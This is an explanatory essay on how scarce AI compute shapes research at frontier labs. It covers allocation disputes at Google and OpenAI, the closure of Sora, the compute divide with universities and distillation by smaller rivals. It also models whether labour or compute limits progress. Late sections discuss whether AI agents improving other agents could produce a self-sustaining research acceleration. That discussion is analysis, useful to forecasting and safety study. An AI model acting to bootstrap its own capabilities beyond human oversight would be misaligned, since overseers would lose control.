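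Google thanked Shazeer for his decades of work when he left, according to Infostart's *Nagy csapás a Google-nek* (2026). In May, five months before the Journal's story, Google had told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" to direct compute to the most important priorities, and that it balances the needs of customers and users against long-term investment in research. Because of that timing, the statement isn't a reply to the claims in the Journal's story. The formal process could work as Google describes even if Brin sometimes goes around it.

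Bloomberg's sources are easier to assess than the Journal's because several of them gave their names. But Dai, Antonoglou and Goldie all founded start-ups after leaving Google, and a story about how hard it is to get compute there may help them recruit.

Goldie says that when she was about to leave Google, the company offered her more compute to stay. Her start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, has since raised $335 million and has about as much compute as Google offered her. Google apparently could find the chips despite the shortage once it risked losing her, so researchers can also get compute by credibly threatening to leave. This works best for researchers whom investors already want to fund, and they don't necessarily have the best experiments.

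### The end of Sora

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app. Altman said the company needed to "concentrate our compute" and product capacity on automated researchers and companies, according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was making difficult decisions about which projects to shelve because it lacked the resources for them. She also said she spends much of her time looking for compute that OpenAI can use soon, The Decoder reports.

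Sora was doing badly by then. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that its downloads had fallen 45% by January. Its users had dropped from about a million to under 500,000, and the app cost about $1 million a day to run, according to LongPort's *From Limelight to Abrupt Exit*, which relays figures from the Journal. Industry sources told Field (*Why OpenAI killed Sora*, 2026) that it also lagged behind competing video models. Some OpenAI employees had been surprised at how many resources the company gave it, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026).

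At $1 million a day, Sora would have cost about $365 million a year, less than 1% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI had committed to spend on compute in 2026. With fewer than 500,000 users, it would have cost more than $2 per user per day. Closing the app therefore freed a useful but small amount of compute, unless the figure leaves out research on new video models. A product that loses this much on each user might well have closed even if chips had been plentiful. The shortage may have sped up the decision, but Sora's closure is weak evidence that a lack of compute forces companies to drop valuable work.

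Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems. He said Sora's models belonged to a different "branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, and that it was very hard to pursue both. OpenAI kept image generation in ChatGPT because it uses the GPT architecture. Improvements to GPT's underlying technology can also improve image generation, whereas a separate family of video models needs its own training runs and experiments.

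OpenAI is continuing the Sora research programme for robotics, and the team has moved to longer-term projects such as world models (models that predict how an environment will change), according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. A consumer product lost its compute while some long-term research continued, the opposite of what Hassabis reportedly complained about at Google. Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, and Brockman answered, "absolutely, yes". The decision was a bet, and he didn't claim to know what the alternative would have produced.

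### Why did Anthropic limit Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most powerful model, and gave access only to selected partners, saying that the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. According to Mint, OpenAI suggested another reason in its April memo to investors, citing the analyst Ben Thompson's view that a shortage of compute might have influenced the decision. The memo adds very little to Thompson's argument, because OpenAI was repeating an outsider's interpretation in a document meant to show that it had more compute than Anthropic.

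Better evidence comes from Anthropic itself. Before the announcement, the company accidentally made public a draft blog post about Mythos. According to The Information, Anthropic wrote in the draft that the model was very expensive to serve and would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic wrote this before OpenAI's memo and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the cost of its own product. Compute would probably have delayed a general release even if the model had posed no unusual risk.

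But high costs don't explain why Anthropic chose particular partners. It could have sold access to anyone at a price high enough to keep demand within its capacity, and the draft warned that the model would be very expensive for customers. Choosing who gets access makes more sense if Anthropic was worried about what some users would do with the model. Still, a very high price might have annoyed subscribers already putting up with outages, and a company would rather cite caution than a shortage of chips.

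Security and compute may each have been enough to prevent a general release, in which case neither was the sole reason. The security risk seems to explain the choice of partners better, and the cost of serving the model is a separate reason for the delay. The dispute is about compute for inference, since Anthropic had already trained the model. A shortage could have affected who used the model but had not prevented the research behind it.

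### Which work loses out?

Work that doesn't contribute to a company's main language model seems the most likely to go short of compute. At OpenAI, for example, video lost out to the GPT models. Dai says that Google researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini, because that makes more sense to the leadership. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of models, says that some researchers at the top labs work on language models even though their real interests are elsewhere, because doing so gets them chips and promotions and they may get no chips otherwise.

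Long-term research is probably vulnerable too, though the evidence is more mixed. Hassabis' reported frustration and Dai's account of short-term projects both suggest that it is. But Chen says OpenAI uses more compute for exploratory research than for training the models it releases. This fits Denain and Wu's estimates, although "exploratory" could include a year-long search for a new method as well as hundreds of small tests for the next GPT model.

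These cases involve only two companies, and most of the witnesses are either executives defending a decision or people who left because they disagreed with one. Researchers who got the compute they wanted, or whose rejected ideas were bad, have less reason to talk to journalists. There is also no period of plentiful compute to compare these cases with. With twice as many chips, the same Google leaders might have spent the extra ones on an even larger Gemini. Dai would then still have had to leave, because of their priorities rather than the shortage.

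Vulnerable work can also get a smaller share of compute and still grow. If a company quadruples its compute and cuts long-term research from 20% of the total to 10%, long-term research gets twice as much compute as before. The researchers could fairly complain that the company cares less about their work, even though they could run more experiments. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published figures that would show whether this has happened. The accounts show what researchers at these companies feel pressure to work on, but not how many valuable ideas went untested because of it.

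## Does having more compute lead to broader research and a lasting lead?

Many of the researchers who left Google and OpenAI disagreed with their managers about which projects deserved compute. A company with more compute should need to turn down fewer projects. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of leading to a major advance. A lab with enough compute for five projects has a 41% chance of at least one success, and a lab with enough for twenty has an 88% chance. The larger lab can also survive more failures and test each idea at a large enough scale to convince people.

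But the 88% figure holds only if the projects succeed or fail independently. Suppose all twenty are variations on the same language model and share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 49%, compared with the smaller lab's 41%. The larger lab therefore gets the full benefit of its extra compute only if it uses it to test ideas that don't rely on the same assumptions.

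### Did OpenAI's research get broader?

OpenAI's research appears to have narrowed even though its compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, which suggests that a lack of compute wasn't what had kept it narrow. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), republished from the Financial Times, reports that ten current and former employees said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. People close to the company said that executives often refused compute to researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too little to show whether an idea worked. The small allocations may be even more wasteful than the refusals, because the company uses up compute and learns very little.

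Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects". Both accounts could be true, because hundreds of long-term projects could all be about language models.

Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study continual learning, a model's ability to learn from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said the company's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff. But according to The Irish Times, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki also disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing language-model design was more promising. With more chips, OpenAI could more easily have let Tworek try his approach, but he and Pachocki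 would still have disagreed about its promise.

Work outside language models could still have received more compute than before, because OpenAI's total grew so quickly. But Barnett found that the more demanding pre-training innovations came to need twice as much compute each year. If the same was true of experiments in video or robotics, researchers in those fields could run fewer of them once their share of compute fell by more than half. One person said OpenAI had completely wound down some projects unrelated to language models.

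Competition seems to be a large part of why OpenAI has narrowed its focus. In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks. A former employee said that companies trying to have the best model every quarter have to concentrate on what they know best. In March 2026, Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). If competitors' compute grows as quickly as OpenAI's, having more won't relieve this competitive pressure.

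### Companies publish on a narrower range of topics

The most detailed comparison of companies and universities is from before ChatGPT. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, downloaded 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post their work before peer review. They picked out the papers on AI and used a statistical model to group the words in the abstracts into topics. After removing generic topics, they had 557 left. They then measured diversity in several ways, including the Rao-Stirling index:

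diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (share of first topic × share of second topic × distance between them)

Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose a lab works on two topics at a distance of 0.8. If it splits its papers evenly between them, it scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If 90% of its papers are on one topic, it scores 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072.

By this measure, AI research became more diverse after 2012, but the increase stopped around 2017. Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with at least one company author to papers with none, using 30 random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and the hardware for deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). They published relatively little on health, ethics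 or other kinds of AI.

The difference is less clear when Klinger and colleagues compare individual organisations. They studied 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each and estimated in 18 ways how being a company affects the diversity of an organisation's research. In 15 of the estimates, companies' research was less diverse than that of other organisations that published as much, but only five of these differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. The number of papers had a much more consistent effect, with organisations that published more covering more diverse topics in all 18 estimates.

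An organisation with more papers will cover more topics partly by chance, so covering more topics is weak evidence that bigger labs do broader research. The number of papers is also a poor measure of compute. After adjusting for the number of papers, Google and Microsoft had some of the narrowest research, as did MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, though the estimates for individual organisations are very uncertain.

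Each organisation can also broaden its research without broadening the field as a whole. For example, if a lab that works only on language and a lab that works only on vision each add the other's topic, both labs become more diverse, but the field still covers the same two topics.

### Newer measures of breadth

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. It measured how much pairs of papers differed in their words and technical terms, on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap). The diversity of topics in physics and mathematics stayed about the same over the period. In computer science, the average difference between papers fell at an almost constant rate, perhaps slightly more slowly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues think this is because the field has converged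 on deep learning and generative AI.

This doesn't necessarily mean that AI research got narrower. If AI papers resemble one another more than they resemble other computer science papers, the average distance between papers will fall as AI's share grows. When that share rises from 20% to 60%, the chance that two random papers are both about AI rises from 4% to 36%.

Similar wording can also come from similar formatting. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 standard phrases about things like licences and authors' roles, much of the apparent loss of diversity in the health and life sciences disappeared. The share of computer science papers that followed one common seven-section template rose from 1% to 19%, which might explain part of the fall in distance.

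Neither study shows how individual frontier developers have changed since 2020. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted the generative AI papers that five companies published between January 2020 and March 2025. They credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors.

| Company | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (including Google) | 969 | 72 |
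| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |

The count of Meta's papers is probably too low because Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers from its website. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about as much compute as Google DeepMind by Epoch AI's estimates, but had published about one-fifteenth as many papers. DeepMind's output also fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. DeepMind may have stopped some of its research when it took over Gemini, and it may also have been keeping results from competitors. Published papers are therefore a poor guide to what these companies now study.

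Only about 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, according to Strauss and colleagues. But the share at six leading American universities was only 6%, so narrow research isn't limited to the organisations with the most compute.

Companies can also narrow the field indirectly, because other researchers follow their work. In Klinger's data, papers with a company author received an average of 26 citations, compared with 14 for other papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) finds a similar citation advantage for papers funded by large technology companies. But other researchers may cite these papers because the methods work. Klinger and colleagues also acknowledge that some diversity is wasteful, for example when academics stick to old methods because they lack the skills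 or hardware for newer ones.

There is fairly good evidence that AI research has concentrated on deep learning, but only weak evidence that large compute fleets caused this. A large fleet makes broad research possible, but competition and the success of language models give a company reasons to use the extra compute on its main model.

### The gap between companies and universities

Universities are a useful comparison because they have much less compute than the largest labs but are freer to study unprofitable questions. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After deep learning took off in 2012, large companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at the major AI conferences. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the growing gap between large companies and less prestigious universities to access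 to compute, and call it the "compute divide".

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) studied 650 notable models and counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic labs produced about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working without academic partners produced 81% of the large models, and only one of the 23 models released with more than a billion parameters came from academia alone.

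An academic lab could double its training compute every year and still drop out of the top quarter, because the threshold rises with the whole field, so these figures don't show that academic labs had less compute than before. Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware behind papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. Teams that included industry researchers reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams', and about 30% of these teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. The gap was much larger among the biggest models, where the largest language-type model from an academic-led team used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industrial one.

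Academics have partly adapted by studying models that companies release. Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Studying a released model is much cheaper than training a large one, but it gives companies some influence over what academics study. It also depends on companies continuing to share their work. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that all-industry teams were 32 percentage points less likely to release their code than all-academic teams, although this estimate comes from only 94 papers.

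Universities also lack the engineers to run large clusters, and some academics prefer questions that need little compute. Giving universities more chips might increase the scale of their research without broadening it. In Klinger's results, the elite American universities that worked most with companies also tended to have narrow research profiles, which hints at this risk. But this may be because companies choose partners who already share their interests.

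Besiroglu and colleagues argue that public programmes for providing compute, such as the US National AI Research Resource and the UK's AI Research Resource, should favour work that companies are likely to neglect. Examples include close scrutiny of large models, public health, languages with few resources, and risky ideas that combine several approaches.

A public programme could help with many of these without matching a frontier developer's compute. One per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have been about 17,400 H100-equivalents, enough to give more than 2,000 research groups eight each. Eight H100s would have been enough for half of the pre-training innovations in Barnett's catalogue, but not for testing whether an idea still works in a frontier model.

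### Can a company with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai did together. In its April 2026 essay on whether such companies can compete, Epoch AI examines three ways to make up for a tenfold gap: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, and training on the outputs of their models.

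Its test is whether a method helps the poorer company more than the richer one. If "effective compute" means compute multiplied by the efficiency with which a company uses it, then

new gap = old gap × (richer company's efficiency gain ÷ poorer company's efficiency gain)

The gains in this table are invented to show how the test works.

| What happens | Richer company's gain | Poorer company's gain | Gap in effective compute |
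|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt the same method | 3× | 3× | 10× |
| Both adopt a method that works better at large scale | 3× | 2× | 15× |
| The poorer company trains on the richer one's outputs | none | 5× | 2× |

A company with little compute could overtake the leaders most directly by inventing better methods. It has a strong reason to try unusual methods that could save a lot of compute, and it loses less when a training run fails. But richer companies can run more experiments, and some innovations save more compute at larger scales. Richer companies also pay researchers more. Epoch estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Companies with plenty of compute developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, so Epoch doubts that poorer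 companies will innovate much faster.

Copying a system is easier than developing it first, partly because competitors know from a successful release that it can be done. Within seven months, a small academic team used limited public information to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team's system scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and may have used about half the compute.

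However, the richer companies can copy too, especially when the poorer ones publish their methods. The follower also needs time to work out what the leader did and train a new model, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Copying doesn't seem to let a follower skip most of the experiments either, since Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only a minority of the research spending at MiniMax and Z.ai too.

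Training on another model's outputs is the most promising of the three because its benefits are the most one-sided. Developers usually call this "distillation", although the term originally meant copying a model's full set of probabilities rather than just its answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If each exchange had about 10,000 tokens, even 10 million of them would contain 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to distill its R1 model into smaller ones.

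How well distillation works depends on the task. One of the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 has 7 billion parameters, while R1 uses 37 billion for each token. The smaller model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but only 69% of its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A developer could easily mistake a gain on one benchmark for a general improvement.

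The richer companies can also limit distillation by keeping their best models private, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, though that may not have been its main reason. A model that learns to reason from another model's answers will probably still need expensive reinforcement learning. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap severalfold but can't close it completely. The evidence is thin because the studies it comes from measure different things. For example, one counts tokens and another compares model sizes.

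### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company doing well with little compute. Its R1 reasoning model came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. OpenAI hasn't said how it trained o1, so Epoch can only guess that it took about ten times as much, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

DeepSeek's researchers also developed methods that others found useful. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs for the text it has already processed. Group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning, compares several answers to the same question, so the developer doesn't have to train a second model to predict how good each answer should be.

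American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, and this probably gave DeepSeek's researchers a stronger reason to save compute. Albergotti argues more generally that the shortage could be good for innovation because it forces companies to focus. But we don't know what DeepSeek's researchers would have done with ten times as many chips, and they might have tested more ideas. Such stories are also subject to selection bias, since few people write about companies that ran short of chips and produced nothing interesting.

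DeepSeek's methods mostly fail Epoch's test. The company published them, so OpenAI and Google could adopt them too. DeepSeek also benefited from a breakthrough at a richer company, since OpenAI had already shown with o1 that reasoning models worked.

R1 was also more expensive than it may have looked. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $9 million on chips as fast as the H100. If final training runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as they did at Z.ai and MiniMax, the research behind that run would have cost $40 million to $73 million in compute. This is a rough estimate, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently and nobody outside DeepSeek knows the true share. Even $73 million is less than 2% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

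### How long does a lead last?

If two companies' compute grows at the same rate, the gap between them stays the same as a ratio, and so does the time the smaller company needs to reach the larger one's current level:

lag in years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth)

When compute grows fourfold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 20 months behind. If distillation shrinks the gap in effective compute from tenfold to twofold, the lag falls to six months. These figures are for effective compute, and the lag in benchmark scores could be quite different.

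Epoch AI found a roughly constant lag between the best open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the best models overall. The gap between Chinese and American models on its capability index hadn't grown much by April 2026 either. In both cases, the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Better efficiency may have made up the difference, or the compute figures may be misleading because they cover only individual training runs, not whole research budgets.

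How far open models lag also depends on which companies choose to release their models openly. Alibaba has released most of its models openly but kept its best ones closed, so its open models are weaker than the best it can build. Baidu, by contrast, openly released ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as one reason. If the leading open developers all stopped releasing their models, the measured lag would grow even if no company had fallen behind.

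Epoch thinks the gap between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may even be widening. Chinese companies could still get more compute by renting it abroad or smuggling chips. But frontier developers could use their extra compute to run more AI systems that help with research, which would increase their lead even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

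A tenfold advantage in compute therefore seems to help a lot, but smaller advantages don't reliably put a company ahead. Epoch notes that the models with the most training compute aren't always the best, and that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. OpenAI probably had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but a former employee told the Financial Times soon afterwards that Anthropic and Google were widely thought to have stronger models.

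OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users are a "much stickier advantage" than its research, according to Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher quoted in The Irish Times. If she is right, a company with that many users could lose its technical lead for a while and still earn enough to pay for the compute it needs to catch up.

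## Is compute a tighter limit than people and ideas?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had about 50% more compute than Anthropic, but its models weren't clearly better. Something besides compute must matter, and the obvious candidates are the researchers and the quality of their ideas. A lab can't rerun last year with more researchers and fewer chips, so economists estimate how much each matters with a production function, a formula that relates labour and compute to progress.

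### How easily can labour replace compute?

A common choice is a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

progress = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Labour means the work of researchers and of any AI that does the same job. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is near zero, researchers are useless without chips and chips are useless without researchers. As σ approaches 1, the formula simplifies to

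progress = labour^(1−γ) × compute^γ

and a 1% increase in compute raises progress by about γ%.

Suppose a lab's labour grows tenfold while its compute stays the same. Under the simpler formula, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast if the exponent for labour is 0.55, and 6.3 times as fast if it is 0.8. If neither input can replace the other and the lab was already using all its chips, progress doesn't speed up.

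Both exponents have some basis in the literature. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes 0.55 from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A 2025 paper on the determinants of AI progress put compute's exponent at 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for labour if the two sum to 1.

The elasticity matters too, especially for large changes in labour. In this table, labour still has a weight of 0.55 and the lab starts with one unit of each input.

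| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.2× |
| 1 | 3.5× | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 5.1× | no ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps progress no matter how much labour is added. At 1 or above there is no cap, though each addition of labour may help less than the last.

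A ceiling doesn't tell managers what to buy next. For that they need to compare a dollar of compute with a dollar of salaries. In the simpler formula, the extra progress from another dollar is

exponent of the input × progress ÷ current spending on the input

Suppose a lab spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on researchers. If the exponents are 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for researchers, another $1 million of compute raises progress by about 0.75%, while another $1 million of salaries raises it by about 1.4%. People are the tighter limit at this lab, even though compute takes most of the budget. If the exponents are instead 0.2 and 0.8, an extra dollar of salaries raises progress six times as much as an extra dollar of compute.

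A well-run lab would move money from chips to salaries until an extra dollar spent on either gave the same return. At that point neither would be the tighter limit, and each input's share of the budget would equal its exponent. Real labs seem to spend more on research compute than on staff. If 0.2 is the right exponent for compute, either they are wasting a great deal of money on chips or they can't get more good researchers by offering more money. The second explanation is plausible, given that Google spent $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, but 0.2 may also be too low.

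### The same data give opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace people with chips should buy many more chips per person:

log(compute ÷ staff) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

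One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2.58. At that value, the two would be good substitutes, because a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

But a given amount of research compute may become less useful as models grow, because experiments have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second economic model, in which labs need experiments near the size of a frontier model. They divided research compute by training compute to get the number of such experiments a lab could run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In economic theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it implies that researchers and frontier experiments can't replace each other.

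The two results come from two price trends. The price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages, and the labs shifted spending from people to compute, as they would if the two were substitutes. The price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, but the labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't replace it with people.

More data of the same kind probably wouldn't settle the disagreement. With the larger of the two standard errors the paper reports for each estimate, the 95% interval is about 1.3 to 3.9 in the first model and reaches no higher than about 0.7 in the second. The intervals don't overlap, so the answer depends mainly on which model is right.

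The data are also weak. The paper reports only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the years it lists for the four companies add up to 25. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Research compute is the roughest input. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. But Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute that year as on final training runs.

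A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ if it were equally wrong every year, but both estimates could be off if the true ratio changed over time. Assuming a constant ratio affects the second model most, because it means that the number of frontier experiments a lab can run never changes. Research compute is also calculated as training compute divided by three, so training compute appears on both sides of the second model's equation. This accounts for some of the model's almost perfect fit to the data.

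Both models treat the benefit of small tests as fixed. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier's scale gives the right answer, a lab can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute of one frontier run. Researchers have improved their test methods, for example by using low learning rates so that small models rank datasets in the same order as large ones. Such improvements substitute labour for compute, so an elasticity of exactly zero is probably too low, though the paper gives little basis for estimating by how much.

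### Do breakthroughs need many chips?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that good ideas had become scarce. He said companies had spent about five years scaling up the same approach, and that there were now more companies than ideas. He pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, needed two GPUs, and that the transformer's inventors used no more than 64. He accepted that more compute helps a company build the best system, but doubted that research needs the largest clusters.

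Sutskever has a stake in this argument, because his company has far less compute than OpenAI. His examples are still good, and Barnett's catalogue supports him, since eight H100s would have been enough for half the innovations in it.

But these examples count only the chips behind ideas that worked. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas, one of which will improve a frontier model. They run a small test of each idea, using one unit of compute per test, and ten ideas pass. They then run a large test of each of those ten, using 100 units per test, and find the winner. The lab has used 100 units on small tests and 1,000 on large ones, but people will later remember that the winning idea first worked in an experiment that used one unit.

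Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a serious problem, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important as models grew, and Google's PaLM was one of several large models that used it. Developing and trying the idea took little compute, but a lab needed large models to find out how good it was.

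The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such cases may account for much of the progress in algorithms. But according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most progress in software might come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, comparing researchers' ideas with chips leaves out data, an important input.

Better judgement can still save a lot of compute. If the researchers in the example had discarded 80 of the bad ideas without testing them, and a tenth of the rest had passed the small test, the lab would have needed 20 small tests and two large ones, or 220 units instead of 1,100. Sutskever's argument is strongest for this kind of talent. A company with a fifth of the compute could keep up if its researchers were this much better at choosing what to test, though it is hard to identify such researchers in advance.

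### Agents that multiply the ideas to be tested

AI agents can write the code for an experiment, run it and suggest the next one, so a lab's supply of labour can now grow much faster than its headcount. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Kwa works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but the conclusion is his own opinion and others there disagree.

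With an exponent of 0.55 and fixed compute, doubling output per researcher makes progress only 46% faster. Researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a fourfold gain, which it defines as AI being as useful as giving every employee four hours of working time in each hour, but no AI. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. With compute fixed, it would make progress about 2.1 times as fast.

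Agents also make chips more valuable. In the same formula, a fourfold increase in labour makes the next unit of compute 2.1 times as valuable when the lab's existing compute stays the same. Researchers at Anthropic seem to have noticed this effect. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one who said that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what sticks. Another was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This researcher named both ideas and compute as bottlenecks, so the quote doesn't establish which is scarcer.

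Agents need chips too, which blurs the distinction between labour and compute. In the extreme case where agents do all the research, and with the same exponents, a lab should use 55% of its chips to run agents and 45% to run their experiments. Doubling its chips would double both inputs and therefore progress. Compute would then be the tightest limit in a simple sense, because money spent on chips would also buy research labour.

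Better agents could also help build even better ones. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes how sharply experts disagree about whether this feedback could compress several years of progress into one without more chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1 and research compute is fixed, the agents soon reach a ceiling on useful research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. They consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off the same acceleration.

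Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. A self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no growth in human labour or compute, requires

effect of past discoveries on new ones + (effect of discoveries on AI capabilities × effect of capabilities on new discoveries) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change that results from a 1% change in its cause. With invented values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the acceleration dies out. A shortage of compute for experiments would lower the 0.8, because capable agents would have to wait to test their ideas.

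They estimate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. The figure has been about 9% since companies launched coding agents. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4× productivity gain, compared with the required 4×. This rough calculation relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and the 9% appears to be rising. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the paper, so it isn't a fully independent check on their earlier work. The estimate also doesn't settle whether progress can speed up while a company keeps buying chips, as Anthropic has been doing.

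### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders had little chance to study this question inside a frontier developer until 2026. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, headcounts, training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, and conducted about 15 interviews (METR's description, in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

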